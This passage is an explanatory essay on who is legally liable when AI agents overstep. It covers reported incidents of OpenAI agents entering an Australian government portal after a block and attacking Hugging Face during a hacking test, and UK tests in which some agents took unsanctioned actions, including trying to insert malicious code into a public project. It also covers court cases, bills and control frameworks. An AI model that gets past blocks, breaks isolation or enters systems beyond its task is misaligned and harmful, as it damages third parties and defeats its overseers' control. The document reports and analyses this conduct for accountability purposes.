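OpenAI was in the best position to prevent the access. It could have limited which sites the agent could reach, or made the agent stop and ask when a site blocked it. A person watching would have had little chance to intervene without such a pause. The lawyer Everett Lupton told Live Science that nobody can follow every action of an advanced agent, and that companies also need restricted access, detailed logs, approval for sensitive actions and automatic stops.

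The government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it of the access. Either OpenAI's monitoring had failed to detect the access until shortly before the notification, or OpenAI had known for longer and had left the government unable to check its systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discussed the incident publicly on 24 September, and it has since become the subject of a parliamentary inquiry.

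### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, was breached on 11–13 July 2026 during a test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A person spending ten seconds on each would need over eight days without a break. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

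| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents had permission to do | Research healthcare spending | Take part in a cybersecurity test |
| What nobody had authorised | Entry to government systems | An attack on another company |
| Who could best have prevented it | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| When the people involved learned of it | The government heard from OpenAI almost three months later | Hugging Face disclosed it within days, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days after that |
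| Who has answered for it so far | OpenAI notified the government and faces questions from Parliament | OpenAI accepted that its agents did it and published a report |

OpenAI had more warning of the danger in the second case because it was testing the agents for hacking skills. It has called the breach a "warning shot", according to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, and has notified dozens of other organisations affected by its agents. It then scrapped the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met the company's standard for staying within the scope of a task and seeking authorisation.

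The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Live Science reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs with agents. In one of the most serious cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The institute had set up some tasks incorrectly, so agents could not complete them in the expected way, and some looked for other ways. The Medicare agent also went too far after something blocked it. Requiring a check when an agent meets an obstacle would therefore be sensible, whichever mode of control is in force.

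### Who intended the break-in?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. Legislators wrote such laws for people who meant to break in. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything.

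In a case like Medicare, the law has no obvious defendant. The agent is not a legal person, the person who set the task meant to do research, and perhaps nobody at the company knew about the entry. Australia's own offence of unauthorised access to restricted data would raise the same difficulty, because it requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised.

California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but barring that argument doesn't prove intent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, which requires that the defendant acted "knowingly". OpenAI is contesting the case and points to its published report, its slower development and the model it held back. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly under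 consumer protection law, which avoids the question of who meant to break in.

A negligence claim also avoids it. The claimant would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care when using an agent it knew, or should have known, was risky. But negligence law mostly compensates people for damage, and an agent that reads aggregate statistics may cause little damage beyond the cost of investigating it.

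### Amazon v. Perplexity

American judges have begun to decide who an AI agent's actions should be attributed to. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for users. When a user asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to include the identifying text that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent.

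Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that this was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms.

The two companies disagreed about who controlled the Assistant. Amazon attributed the Assistant's autonomous actions to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers directed them. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address, and argued that it had no intent beyond the user's instructions.

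In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan D. Smith wrote for the court that the user, not Perplexity, had used Perplexity's Assistant to gain entry to Amazon's servers. The court had to decide which person had used the Assistant because the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

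Judge Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had committed a crime, its customers might have been guilty of helping it, and he doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people for letting software shop for them.

The court was deciding who "accessed" a computer under a criminal statute, not who had more influence on the purchase. An engineer would probably have divided control differently, since the user chose the goal, say a pair of running shoes under $80, while Perplexity's servers determined the clicks. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and whether, on different facts, it might control the Assistant enough to count as the one accessing the computer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group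 that supported Perplexity's position in court, observed that the ruling also made it unnecessary to decide whether an AI system can have intent.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision. In comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman was more cautious. He thought a provider that did enough for its users would become the legally relevant actor, though the threshold is undefined. He also asked where the ruling leaves users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer who sends an agent to Amazon might be breaking a contract.

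The ruling is also hard to apply to an agent that exceeds its instructions. Suppose a shopper asks for running shoes and the agent breaks into a supplier's private database to compare prices. It would be strange to say that the shopper intentionally "accessed" the database. If the agent's provider did not access it either, the statute covers neither of them, despite the break-in.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint and now alleges that Perplexity's servers contradict what the company told the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's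 employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of the new complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Those claims may test how much control a provider can have before a court treats it as the one gaining entry.

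### A bill aimed at developers and operators

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they did not put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offences.

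Under the bill, responsibility would depend largely on who took an unreasonable risk rather than on who meant to break in. That suits agents better, since people can judge that risk by examining decisions made before the agent started work. The words "had reason to know" should also stop developers from protecting themselves by not testing for hacking skills.

It is less clear whose recklessness counts. An agent can't be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would presumably look at the operator. Hawley has described the same aim, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The stock agent's pharmacist would want to know whether giving the agent access to the pumps was reckless or only unwise.

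The bill had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright discussed what would happen "if it passes". President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Even if the bill becomes law, prosecutors could not use it to punish anyone for the incidents of June and July, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, a different proposal with a similar name, would require large online platforms to admit agents that a user has expressly authorised, within a limited scope and with the right to withdraw permission. Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that these agents would also owe duties of loyalty to consumers. The draft act addresses the situation in the Amazon case more directly than it addresses hacking.

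### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Senators propose more liability for developers, but some contracts shift it to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest AI providers make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Such a clause may settle whether the provider or the customer bears a loss, but it can't bind people who never signed it, and a prosecutor could ignore it. If the stock agent damaged a supplier's computers, the supplier could still sue the provider, which might then use the clause to claim the money back from the hospital.

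As the customer, the hospital should arguably bear part of the risk, because it chooses the agent's task and permissions and can refuse to connect it to the pumps. But the hospital can't inspect the model, retrain it or find out how the agent behaves when something blocks it. Making the hospital solely responsible would break the engineers' principle that nobody should have more responsibility than authority and ability. It would also give the provider less reason to fix faults that only the provider can fix.

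### Should liability follow delegation?

In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss focus on who delegated authority to the system more than on whether a human is nominally in the loop. They argue that once an organisation lets an agent act without prior human review, legal duties should follow from that choice. In their view, the organisation should define the agent's authority in advance and require human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The reviewer must have the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm.

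If OpenAI set the Medicare agent's task, under this proposal it could not defend itself by saying it had asked only for research. It would have to explain why an agent doing research had enough freedom to enter a government system, and why no review took place when the agent was blocked. Those are better questions than whether anyone intended the entry, and OpenAI's records should help answer them.

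The answer is less clear when several organisations delegate in turn. Suppose a health charity had hired the agent and told it to use only published reports. The charity chose to delegate, but the developer determined how reliably the agent follows instructions. Artzt and deVadoss want the parties to allocate responsibility explicitly in advance. But the "solely responsible" clause also does this, and the party with more knowledge wrote it in its own favour. The proposal would therefore need to limit how much responsibility a developer may pass on to its customers.

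### Is an agent like a dangerous dog?

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center draw on medieval English law on animals. They sort AI systems by how much risk the systems pose and whether someone can be held accountable for them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
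|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives wrong advice to businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners would be responsible for "Pomeranian" and "pit bull" agents, with closer regulation of pit bulls. Regulation would keep "wolf" agents away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags", standard data that identify an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests liability like a corporation's, with insurance pools or public funds to pay victims.

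By the team's own test, the agents in the Hugging Face breach seem more like escaped pit bulls than wolves, because OpenAI was their identifiable owner and admitted they were its own. Harvard Magazine therefore seems wrong to present the breach as one version of the wolf scenario.

The Medicare agent also had an owner, but its risk is harder to classify. On 17 June, an agent that gathered healthcare statistics would have looked low-risk. It was dangerous because of how it behaved when blocked and what it could access. An agent's risk category should therefore depend on its permissions and how it behaves in tests, as well as on its owner's intended purpose.

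Who pays could depend on whether an AI agent is treated like a wild animal or like a dog. Under traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does even if he was careful, but a careful dog keeper is liable only if he knew that the dog was dangerous. The Medicare access came almost a month before the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI might argue that it did not yet know of the danger. The stricter rule would make that argument irrelevant, and it seems fairer to outsiders such as the Australian government, who have no say in how a developer controls its agents.

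If the agent had displayed an identifying tag and the portal had recorded it, the government might have avoided much of its three-month wait. But someone has to attach the tag, and Perplexity left out the text that would have identified its Assistant because Amazon could have used that text to block it. The law will therefore probably have to require owners to identify their agents.

### Control as getting what one wants

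*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as being able to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, a person can be in control without directing a machine's every move, and can lose control without the machine gaining any.

They name four requirements for control. People must be able to set and change goals. People also need a working control loop that senses, decides and intervenes. The system must have enough capacity to handle whatever gets in its way, which they call requisite variety. The goals of the system's parts must also be aligned enough with its higher-level goals and with one another. Control is relative to a person or group and to a level, so someone can keep control of one goal while losing control of another.

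In the Medicare case, the person who wanted spending figures may have been in control at the level of the research task, if the agent returned good figures. OpenAI lost control at a higher level, assuming it also wanted its agents to stay out of other people's systems. The agent's subgoal of getting past an obstacle conflicted with that aim. The Australian government lost control of who could enter its portal, and its control loop did not work for almost three months because the government could not respond to an entry it didn't know about.

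This is the most precise of the three descriptions, and it explains why a user might be satisfied with an agent that has done something seriously wrong. An engineer could use the four requirements to decide what to repair. They are much less useful to a court because Australia, OpenAI and the user each had their own goals, and knowing which of them lost control does not determine who owed what to whom. A court would still need a rule, such as the one Artzt and deVadoss propose or a keeper's liability, before it could order anyone to pay for the investigation.
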